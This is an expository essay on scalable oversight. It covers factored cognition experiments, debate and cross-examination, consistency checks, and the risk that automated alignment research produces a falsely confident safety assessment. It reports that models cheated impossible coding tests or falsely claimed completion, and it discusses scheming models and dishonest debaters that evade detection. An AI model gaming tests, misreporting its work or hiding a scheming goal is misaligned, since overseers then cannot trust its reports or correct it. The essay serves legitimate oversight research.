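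Kotawala proves that when each question has a single answerer, coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole only if no constraint links one part to another. A program can repair the total by replacing the numbers with the nearest coherent set, but someone first has to tell it that exactly one of the four outcomes will happen. Asking another language model to reconcile the answers was one of three remedies that either failed or made things worse. If every model answered all four questions coherently, their average would be coherent too, but this takes four times as many answers and the models no longer divide the work. Bowkis and colleagues also think existing oversight schemes have yet to solve the problem of recombining uncertain, correlated judgements.

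### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought had 103 programmers solve puzzles in relay, as Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website with math problems that usually require a short program. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer had ten minutes and then handed the code and notes to someone new to the puzzle.

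The players started 40 puzzles and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. They spent an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Solo players would therefore probably have solved many more than four in the same time. But the work was spread unevenly, with 15 puzzles getting at most five turns each, and there was no solo group for comparison. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

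The longest relay had 41 players and failed at least partly because one line of code gave the first digit of a number the wrong starting value. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Recognising even this one-line bug required understanding both the puzzle and the program, and a ten-minute turn was hardly enough for that. One participant recalls getting ten pages of notes and needing the whole turn to read them. The same participant made good progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

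Relay is only a loose test of factored cognition, because players could read the original puzzle and everyone's notes, and they didn't have to divide the work into independent questions. Ought (2018) describes it as a way to explore which strategies people come up with when the software doesn't impose a tree of questions and answers. Ought's other program, Mosaic, required such a tree.

### Arguments about film reviews

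A later experiment by Ought tested the combining step more directly, by examining whether people could judge a claim about a text they had never read (*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, 2020). According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, the work involved no machine learning and was meant to test whether schemes such as iterated amplification could work.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then made the best case for the claim, using subclaims and a few short quotations to support each one. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each participant saw only one step. Some judged a subclaim from its quotations, and others judged the main claim on the assumption that all the subclaims were true.

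At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did. This rule makes it hard for a false claim to pass, but it also rejects many true ones. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$).

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
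| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations, in one step | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the judges' accuracy, because Ought chose the passing mark for each row after seeing the results. They mean little on their own, since even people who saw only the claim, and were therefore guessing, scored 55% in the first row. With a different mark for the arguments with subclaims, nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed, so fewer than 60% of the verdicts were correct. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment offers some evidence that people with little context can catch bad arguments, but not that they do so reliably.

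The nine false claims that passed are more informative than the totals. One was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations seemed to be strong evidence because the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. The rest of the review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered for any short quotation to convey. Careful judges would accept the claim based on the quotations, just as the overseer of section 2 would accept the 120 seats.

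Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film had a political message and that the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. Neither establishes that the message was the reason for the excitement, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges could have seen this gap from the subclaims alone, but they overlooked it. The second expert couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. Ought lists such overlooked gaps as a cause in eight of the nine cases and suggests letting the second expert write explanations as well, but it didn't test this.

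### The case against dividing the work

Critics think these results were predictable, because companies divide intellectual work every day and are bad at it. For example, when a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract together, the owner knows what the deal is supposed to achieve and the lawyer knows the law. An owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract, because neither of the two knows which parts of their own knowledge the other lacks. Businesses have had centuries and strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and they still haven't. Good intentions aren't enough, since most people in a slow, confused bureaucracy are trying to help.

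Some work divides well, such as work on an assembly line. But anyone who relies on factored cognition to align AI needs a way to divide nearly every hard question that comes up, including those that arise from dividing other questions. If people divide just one crucial question badly and lose an important consideration, the whole effort may fail.

For example, ten people on an engineering project may have to keep explaining things to each other, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, or to recognise that the customer never needed what was specified. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each wouldn't understand enough of each other's work to notice these solutions.

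Another objection, probably the most relevant one to reviewing documents in parts, is that a helper in a tree of questions reports and leaves, and so can't object to anything that comes up later. In a meeting, someone can say nothing for an hour and then speak up when a colleague suggests a plan they know won't work. The overseer of section 2 of the ferry study knows that the boat has 120 seats but has no reason to mention it. By the time another overseer brings up 180 fares, the only person who could object has left.

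In a large tree, an alarming or persuasive answer may also get further up than a dull, correct one, because each person decides which answers to pass on. This can happen even if nobody is trying to mislead anyone.

### What supporters reply

Supporters argue that a tree of model copies would work better than a company. Copies of the same model have no careers to protect, and developers can design an elaborate procedure once and have every copy follow it, whereas a company has to train each employee. This is a good reply because it addresses the difficulty of coordination, the critics' main complaint. At least one critic accepts it but adds that supporters should then be testing such procedures with people. Trees of $10^{30}$ helpers may also have strategies that no human organisation has, but this argument is weaker because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and it isn't clear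 why that would reverse.

Better software could also help. Players in the relay experiment did well when they got a clear next step, so a program could require one from every player. Ought designed Mosaic to support pointers, references that let a person open a longer text or an earlier answer only when needed. The combining judge of the ferry study could then get a short claim about revenue and open the calculation behind it. This avoids passing the whole document up the tree, but a judge with 15 minutes can't open everything and may never look at the seat numbers without a reason to suspect them. Pointers work best when each claim comes with a list of the assumptions it uses. A judge can also send a helper another question, which partly answers the objection about helpers who leave, but only if the judge knows what to ask.

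Supporters also point to large projects that people complete in parts. Goldhaber and Evans mention the electric car, where some people design the engine and battery while others work on the steering or test the safety. Companies also keep hiring, which they would hardly do if the extra people contributed nothing. However, everyone at a car company knows that they are building a car and can ask a colleague about the battery. Such projects are evidence that people who share a lot of context can divide work, but participants in factored cognition share much less. The machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a better example, although each of its parts had an exact statement.

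Much of the disagreement is about two different tasks, finding a good solution and checking an argument. The examples from business mostly involve finding a solution, which requires someone to know in advance how to divide the problem. In Ought's film experiment, an expert had already divided the argument and other people only had to check it, which is often easier. Oversight may require only checking, provided that someone can be trusted to write the argument. The film reviews suggest that even checking is hard when the important evidence is spread out or missing.

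### Isolated questions for a language model

Researchers can also give the small tasks to a model. In an early experiment by the research group EleutherAI, GPT-3 evaluated nested sums such as $(9 + (1 - 3) \times 7) \times 6$. With one level of nesting, it got 66% right when it wrote out each step and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, these figures fell to 17% and 2%, because one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong.

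In a branching version, separate calls evaluated functions and another call combined the results. This version scored only 22%, 6% and 1% at the three depths. An error in the published prompt for the combining step may partly explain the low scores. Its example gives the value of $f(5)$ as 5 but then calculates with 44, the correct value. If the model saw that example, it learned to ignore the answers it was supposed to combine.

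Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested isolation more directly with a model of the Claude 1.3 generation. One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. In the isolated version, the model lists sub-questions, a fresh call answers each one without seeing the original question, and a last call combines the answers. In the other versions, the model works in a single context, either reasoning step by step or asking and answering its own sub-questions.

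The researchers tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model actually reached its answer. In one test, they added something that might bias the model, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. In another, they inserted mistakes into the reasoning, which should change the final answer if that answer depends on the reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Change with a biased prompt | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes |
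|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | −11.3 points | 9.6 |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | −16.0 points | 28.7 |
| Sub-questions in isolation | 81.8% | −3.6 points | 33.6 |

Answering the sub-questions in isolation lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, or about 46 of the 1,200 questions, compared with answering them in one context. It also made the model much harder to bias, because the isolated calls didn't include the user's suggestion. Using sub-questions wasn't enough to provide this protection, since the version that answered them in one context was the most easily biased of the three. Isolation can also hide a fact that a call needs, and the researchers had to revise their examples when the model wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own. The questions were short and the model is long outdated, so the study doesn't show how large the accuracy loss or the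 protection from bias is today.

Isolation also works only if the sub-question leaves out the misleading information. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that preferred whichever of two applicants for a nursing job was a woman, but never mentioned gender in its explanations. A sub-question about which applicant is more compassionate could still include the words "man" and "woman".

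Their method has the model explain its answer, removes every part of the question that the explanation didn't mention, and asks again. On questions that came with a misleading hint, they measured the correlation between how much a piece of information affected the answer and how often the explanation mentioned it. For a small Qwen model, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87. In consistency checks, this kind of removal could hide errors. If a reviewer approved section 7 without mentioning the seat count, the method would remove the seat count, and the second review couldn't check it.

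### When the question gets lost

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini break each problem into about nine subtasks, answer them and give its confidence in each answer. People without special expertise answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined all the answers. The study used only problems on which the model had low confidence in its overall answer.

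Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required a web search, 25 points on questions about long texts, and 18 points on very difficult exam questions. It fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, though the study had only about 15 of these. The gain on long texts is weak evidence about human oversight, because people received just 0.5% of those subtasks and the model did nearly all the others. It is also unclear whether participants saw the model's proposed answers, because the paper states in one section that they did and in another that they answered without viewing them.

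The method did not improve results on any of the three deception detection tests, in which the overseer has to decide whether someone in a conversation, often an AI, is hiding something. Instead of dividing up that question, the model divided up the topic of the conversation. If an AI was giving gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening, and no one was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. This is a dropped commitment in the plan for the review itself. People could have answered every subtask correctly without getting any closer to knowing whether the AI was hiding something.

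Someone therefore has to check the division as well as the parts. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 questions that a Qwen model had split into steps. In 103 cases, or 86%, the steps still matched the original question. The Qwen model is from 2024, and newer models should do better. But in October 2026, Shi and colleagues wrote that it was still an open question which tasks can usefully be divided and how to divide them while preserving the purpose of the oversight.

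Some tasks avoid the problem because the partial judgements never have to agree with each other. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who can't give the right answer but can rule out a wrong one, much as a heart specialist might know only that a patient's illness isn't heart failure. Suppose each question has $K$ options and an expert rules out one of the wrong options at random. If the AI picks the ruled-out option in a share $q$ of cases, its accuracy is

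$$1 - (K-1)q.$$

With four options and $q = 10\%$, the AI is right 70% of the time, even though no expert knew any of the correct answers. The combining step here is just counting. The ferry study can't be checked this way, because an expert with only section 2 can't rule out 120 seats, and an expert with only section 7 can't rule out 180 fares.

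## Questioning separate copies of a model to expose inconsistencies

When each overseer sees only part of a document, nobody compares the ferry's 120 seats with the 180 fares. But isolation can help an overseer who questions separate copies of a model. Detectives question suspects in separate rooms so that neither can adjust a story to fit the other's. Separating copies of a model is easier, since a developer only has to run two calls that share no text. If one copy outputs 120 as the ferry's number of seats and the other outputs 180, at least one answer is wrong, and the overseer can see this without knowing anything about ferries.

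### Debate

The best-known scheme of this kind grew out of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In that paper, two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information as the winner, and the other loses. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument until it reaches a claim the judge can assess, without giving the judge a full list of pros and cons.

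The same method could handle a long document. When the answer is something like a 100-page report, Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small parts of it. A critic of the ferry study could quote one sentence from section 2 and one from section 7, and the judge would need only those two sentences to see the contradiction. This depends on the critic having read the whole study.

Debate rests on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting primes shows why this might be true. Alice says how many primes are below a million and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. This depends heavily on Bob knowing which half is wrong each time.

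### Pinning down an ambiguous claim

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of debate at OpenAI in which people played all the roles. The questions were tricky physics puzzles, and the goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Dishonest debaters often avoided being caught by changing what their words meant.

One puzzle involves an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill over only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this didn't work reliably with 250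 characters and a judge who was new to the subject.

The remedy is cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about the debate after that point, so it can't fit its answer to whichever meaning has become convenient. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers.

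For example, consider a debate about the number of primes up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater claims nine. After one round, the dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims five and the honest one four. The dishonest debater could get to five by counting three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, both counts are right, but adding them counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, the counts can be added, but the second is wrong because the range contains only one prime, 7.

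Before choosing what to attack, the honest debater asks a saved copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater attacks the second count, and the judge only has to look at the numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

The copies could also give different answers, but this is risky. If each copy chooses one of two meanings, the first with probability $p$, the chance that ten answers include both is

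$$1 - p^{10} - (1-p)^{10}.$$

If ten copies of a model independently choose between two incompatible answers at random, the chance that at least two copies contradict each other is 99.8%. The chance is still 65% if each copy gives the rarer answer only one time in ten. An honest model in a debate that words its answer carelessly one time in ten is just as likely to contradict itself, and its opponent may show the judge only the two answers that clash.

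For the ferry study, someone defending section 7 might say that the 180 fares include standing passengers. An overseer could take a copy of the writer saved just after it finished section 7, before anyone had mentioned the 120 seats, and ask it whether the fares include standing passengers. If that copy says every passenger has a seat, the explanation was probably invented afterward.

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but give no success rate. They worry about training models this way because they suspect the game has no stable solution. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but has to be predictable to its own copies, and the opponent is a copy of the same model.

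### What a second prover adds

Complexity theory offers a reason to expect isolation to help. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. With one prover, the verifier can check answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect moves in a board game with a limited number of turns.

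Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that a verifier questioning two provers who can't communicate can check a "yes" answer to any problem in the class NEXP. Such an answer has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long. For a question of 100 symbols, it could have $2^{100}$ steps, too many for anyone to read. Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP in the same way. Nearly all experts think NEXP is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

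The advantage comes from preventing the prover from adapting. A single prover can make each answer fit the questions so far. With two provers, the verifier puts all its questions to the first one, then picks one of them at random and puts it to the second. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so its answers amount to a fixed table. If the first prover bends even one of $m$ answers away from that table, the verifier notices with a probability of at least $1/m$. After $k$ rounds, the chance of escaping is at most

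$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k.$$

With 100 questions and 1,000 rounds, this is about 1 in 23,000.

Some of this carries over to prose, since developers can isolate copies of a model, choose questions at random and keep the questions short. But the provers in the theorem give exact answers to exact questions, so any difference between their answers is a real disagreement. Two honest copies of a language model may answer "120 seats" and "room for about 130 people", and someone then has to decide whether they disagree. Models' answers also vary at random, and their computing power is limited.

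A more important difference is that the verifier in the theorem catches the provers even if they agree on a consistent lie beforehand, because it can test their fixed answers against the problem itself. A report about ferries has no such test. Two copies of a model can also easily make the same mistake without coordinating, because they learned from the same data.

### Why spot checks need redundancy

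Random questions work badly for checking a long document of ordinary text. A report with 20 sections has 190 pairs of sections. If exactly one pair contains a contradiction and a reviewer compares 19 random pairs, the chance of finding it is 19/190, or 10%. Even with ten contradictory pairs, the reviewer would miss all of them about a third of the time. Comparing 19 pairs also means reading 38 sections, counting repeats, so reading the whole report once would take less time.

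Comparing sections is more likely to expose an error that contradicts many of them. Suppose every section of the ferry study begins with a list of the main figures it uses, and one of the 20 lists gives 180 seats instead of 120. That list contradicts the other 19, so 19 of the 190 possible pairs of sections reveal the error, compared with one pair without the lists. Nineteen random comparisons would find it 88% of the time. Like shared notes, the lists help only with figures that someone thought to include.

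Formal proofs can spread errors much more widely. According to Sudan's *Probabilistically checkable proofs*, random consistency checks can reveal errors if the proof is in the right format. The format uses polynomials because two different polynomials of degree $d$ or less can agree in at most $d$ places. For example, the values 1, 2 and 3 at $x = 0$, 1 and 2 lie on the line $x + 1$. If the last value changes to 4, the new curve is $1 + x/2 + x^2/2$. The two lists differ in one entry out of three, but the two curves agree only at 0 and 1. Comparing them at a random whole number from 0 to 999 would reveal the change 99.8% of the time.

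Babai and colleagues use this property to check a huge sum without adding it up. The prover claims a total and describes it with a polynomial. The verifier picks a random value for one variable, and the prover then describes the smaller sum that remains. A prover who starts with a false total almost always has to give a false polynomial in each later round, until the verifier can do the last calculation itself. With $m$ variables, polynomials of degree at most $d$ in each variable, and $N$ values to choose from, the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most $dm/N$. For 20 variables, degree 3 and 6,000 values, this limit is 1%.

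Nobody knows how to write a feasibility study in this form. A proof can be written this way because every step is already exact, as in machine-checked Lean proofs.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

Debate is supposed to do better than random checking because the honest debater knows where to look. Barnes and Christiano (2020) report in *Debate update* that this often fails, because a dishonest debater can build an "obfuscated argument", which both sides know leads to a wrong conclusion although neither can find the faulty step.

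Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, because there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making substantial progress toward factoring the number. Choosing one of them at random doesn't help, since the dishonest debater splits that claim in two again. If an argument has 1,024 small steps and one of them is wrong, ten random choices between halves lead to the wrong step in one of every 1,024 debates on average.

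Cross-examination doesn't help either, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is. Its copies can all give the same sincere answers about any particular step.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent fails to find a mistake, because many honest arguments look the same, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that they contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably learn to recognise the factoring trick, but they were able to build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, the debater adds sub-claims that sound relevant and have about an even chance of being true if the main claim is false. After enough of these, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

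This also weakens the case for NEXP, because the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano think a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

### Making the other side find the error

One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, but the full written argument can be enormous. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates and changes who has to find the mistake.

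Alice, the prover, answers a question and splits her argument into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each combination of sub-claims is to be true. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She splits that sub-claim into smaller ones, Bob gives new probabilities, and she scores if they show that his earlier estimate was off in the direction she named. In the last round, a human judges a small claim directly.

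Suppose Alice gives ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. In the original game, Bob would lose because he couldn't find the false one. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which is enough to reject Alice's conclusion. To score much, Alice would have to pick the false sub-claim, the only one for which 90% is badly wrong. She can't identify it, so she will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 0.1, and gain almost nothing.

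The price is that Bob can also cast doubt on good arguments. For an honest Alice to win, she must be able to answer every sub-question that comes up, and her argument must be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. In a chain of ten steps that all have to be true, $\rho = 10$, and a 5% chance of error in each step could give the conclusion up to a 50% chance of being wrong.

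The ferry study is closer to the chain because its conclusion about costs can depend on a single figure for seats, so a contradiction about that figure matters. Even if the study were right, an honest prover might not be able to defend it. This errs on the side of safety, because an honest Bob can still win on average against a false argument that isn't stable. For mathematical claims, which usually depend on every step, the paper suggests machine-checked proofs instead.

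The method may also require a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's computation grows with the number of sub-claims $q$ as $q \cdot 2^{3q}$, so going from five to ten multiplies it by about 65,000. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$ for $d$ rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for the drug studies and 100,000 for the ten-step chain. The guarantees hold on average, not for every question, and assume that the final human judgements are sound. The main theorem in the original 2025 version was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision has the corrected proof. The result remains theoretical, with experiments on language models left for later work.

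### Checking answers that nobody can grade

Overseers can also look for contradictions without a debate. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that people can't grade a model that is better than they are, but can often tell when two of its answers contradict each other. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage.

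The chess engine Leela plays far better than any human, but it sometimes evaluates equivalent positions differently. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning. Yet Leela's evaluations of such equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A search designed to provoke failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A strong model's remaining errors may therefore be too rare for spot checks to find by chance.

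The language models of the time did much worse at forecasting. The table shows how often their answers strongly violated a rule, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to answer the opposite too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
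| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| World records don't get worse over time, and similar rules | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities fit together (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

These models are long outdated. In the last column, the instruction nearly eliminated the violations it was aimed at but didn't help with the other two rules. Violations of those rules rose by only about five questions each, so the increases may be noise. Still, a developer who trains a model to pass certain checks can't assume that its answers have become consistent in general.

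*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) has a longer list of rules. One is that the probabilities of two events must add up to the probability that at least one happens plus the probability that both do. If a model gives a strike a 40% chance, a storm 30%, at least one of them 60% and both 20%, the sums are 70% and 80%, so at least one of the four numbers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. The four specialist forecasts that added up to 2.50 break a similar rule.

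For each check, someone has to know how the answers should be related. In the ferry study, the rule might be that the number of fares sold for a full crossing can't exceed the number of seats on the boat. An overseer who thinks of this rule can ask one copy about seats and another about fares without reading the sections in between. Without the rule in mind, the overseer will probably never ask the two questions together.

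Consistent answers can also all be false. A chess engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all the chess checks in the study but be useless. Fluri and colleagues warn against fully trusting a model just because it passes. If the ferry study listed 180 seats in every section and the real boat had 120, every copy that had read it would answer 180, and only checking the boat or its plans would reveal the error.

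## Safety assessments assembled from many pieces of AI research

If every section of the ferry study gives the same wrong number of seats, the city may lose money. A similar fault in a document that declares a new AI system safe could do much more damage. AI companies increasingly use AI agents for the research behind such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues, writing at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the resulting safety assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

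### From one agent to the next

The argument starts from a plan for automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Copies of the current model, Agent N, work with people on research about its successor, Agent N+1. This work produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment can be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement of the evidence. It must also be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred of the systems it rates at a 1% risk is scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

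Bowkis and colleagues worry that the research done under this plan will contain serious errors that nobody notices, so that a company deploys a misaligned system believing confidently that it's safe. The plan could also fail because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, but they set those possibilities aside.

Some research, such as a mathematical proof, is easy to check. Other tasks are *fuzzy*, with no clear criteria for success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. They reliably recognise a bus in a photo, though it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. For example, most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment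 of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

A safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this kind. One is judging how much a test result reveals about real behaviour. Researchers cannot safely put an AI in a position to do serious harm just to find out whether it will, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests. The other is combining results whose errors may be related.

Physicists could correct their mistake because a wrong theory of light did no harm in the meantime. In many fields, researchers can try something, observe the outcome and adjust. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment research may lack tasks that provide this kind of feedback safely. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, researchers may not have clear evidence of the error until harm occurs.

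### Errors that reviewers don't expect

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in research may be harder to find when an agent makes them than when a person does. Developers train models on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce far more papers than people can read carefully, and later agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

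Models do report false successes. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But researchers caught these cases, so they are only indirect evidence about errors that escape review. Direct evidence is hard to get because reviewers haven't noticed those errors.

### Two tests that fail together

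A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on is correct and states its uncertainty accurately. Suppose two papers describe tests of whether Agent N+1 is scheming. One test puts it in simulated situations, and the other searches its internal computations for signs of deception. Each test misses a scheming model 10% of the time, as its paper accurately reports, and Agent N+1 passes both.

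If the two tests each have a 10% chance of missing a scheming model and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss it is only 1% ($0.1 \times 0.1$). But perhaps both work only if the model can't tell a test from real use. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and neither test can fail in any other way, the tests always fail together and the chance that both miss a scheming model is 10%.

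To see how this affects the conclusion, suppose that Agent N+1 had a 20% chance of scheming before the tests and that a model that isn't scheming always passes. If both tests miss a scheming model with probability $q$, the remaining risk after two passes is

$$\frac{0.2q}{0.2q + 0.8}.$$

The risk is about 0.25% if the tests are independent and 2.4% if they fail together. A company willing to accept a risk of 1% would deploy the model in the first case but not in the second.

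Real evidence will usually be somewhere in between. Let $s$ be the probability that the shared assumption is wrong and $e$ the probability that a test fails for its own reasons when the assumption holds. With $k$ tests, the chance that all of them miss a scheming model is

$$s + (1-s)e^k.$$

If $s$ is 5% and $e$ is about 5.3%, each test still misses 10% of the time. Two tests both miss 5.3% of the time and ten tests all miss 5.0% of the time, so the last eight add almost nothing. If the ten tests were independent, the chance that all of them miss would be one in ten billion.

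A person who reads only the first paper sees a test with a 10% miss rate, whether or not the second test shares its weakness. Even if the first paper states its assumption openly, the reader still has to know that the second paper relies on it too. This hidden dependence between the two pieces of evidence is a cross-section defect, but a search for conflicting statements would not find it because the papers agree. Their agreement also makes the assessment look strong. Dividing the papers among reviewers hides the shared assumption, just as dividing a contract among reviewers hides conflicting clauses.

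Comparing every pair of papers may not be enough either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are. Suppose three tests each fail 10% of the time, and any two fail together 1% of the time, as independent tests would. If the third test also fails whenever two do, all three fail together 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, which nobody could discover from the failure rates of the pairs.

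The dependence can come from the agents, which share training data and often weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It can also come from human reviewers with the same biases, or from methods and assumptions that a whole field takes for granted. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

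Investors made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They treated mortgages in different places as largely separate risks, based on data from years when house prices were rising. Then prices fell across the country.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

One remedy is to base the assessment on a few important papers, which have fewer possible dependencies. But if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues think it may also help to draw the dependencies as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram used in safety engineering to show how the probability of each claim depends on others. However, the network can include only the links that someone has thought of, and the researchers expect many to be unknown.

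Trusting AI research less would make readers more cautious about any single paper, but it wouldn't solve the problem of dependence. If a reader doubles the assumed error rate of each paper to 20% and then multiplies the rates for ten papers as if they were independent, the estimated chance that all ten are wrong is still only about one in ten million.

Developers could try to teach the agents to make better assessments by training them on a task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hoping that the skill carries over to designing new tests. But nobody can check whether it has carried over without being able to judge the new tests. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, an agent that predicts their results perfectly has learned to reproduce their errors.

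Bowkis and colleagues think better training and software for human judges would help, but not enough. Debate and similar schemes split the judgement into smaller questions, but some of these are still fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Existing schemes also mostly combine the answers by simple logic, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other.

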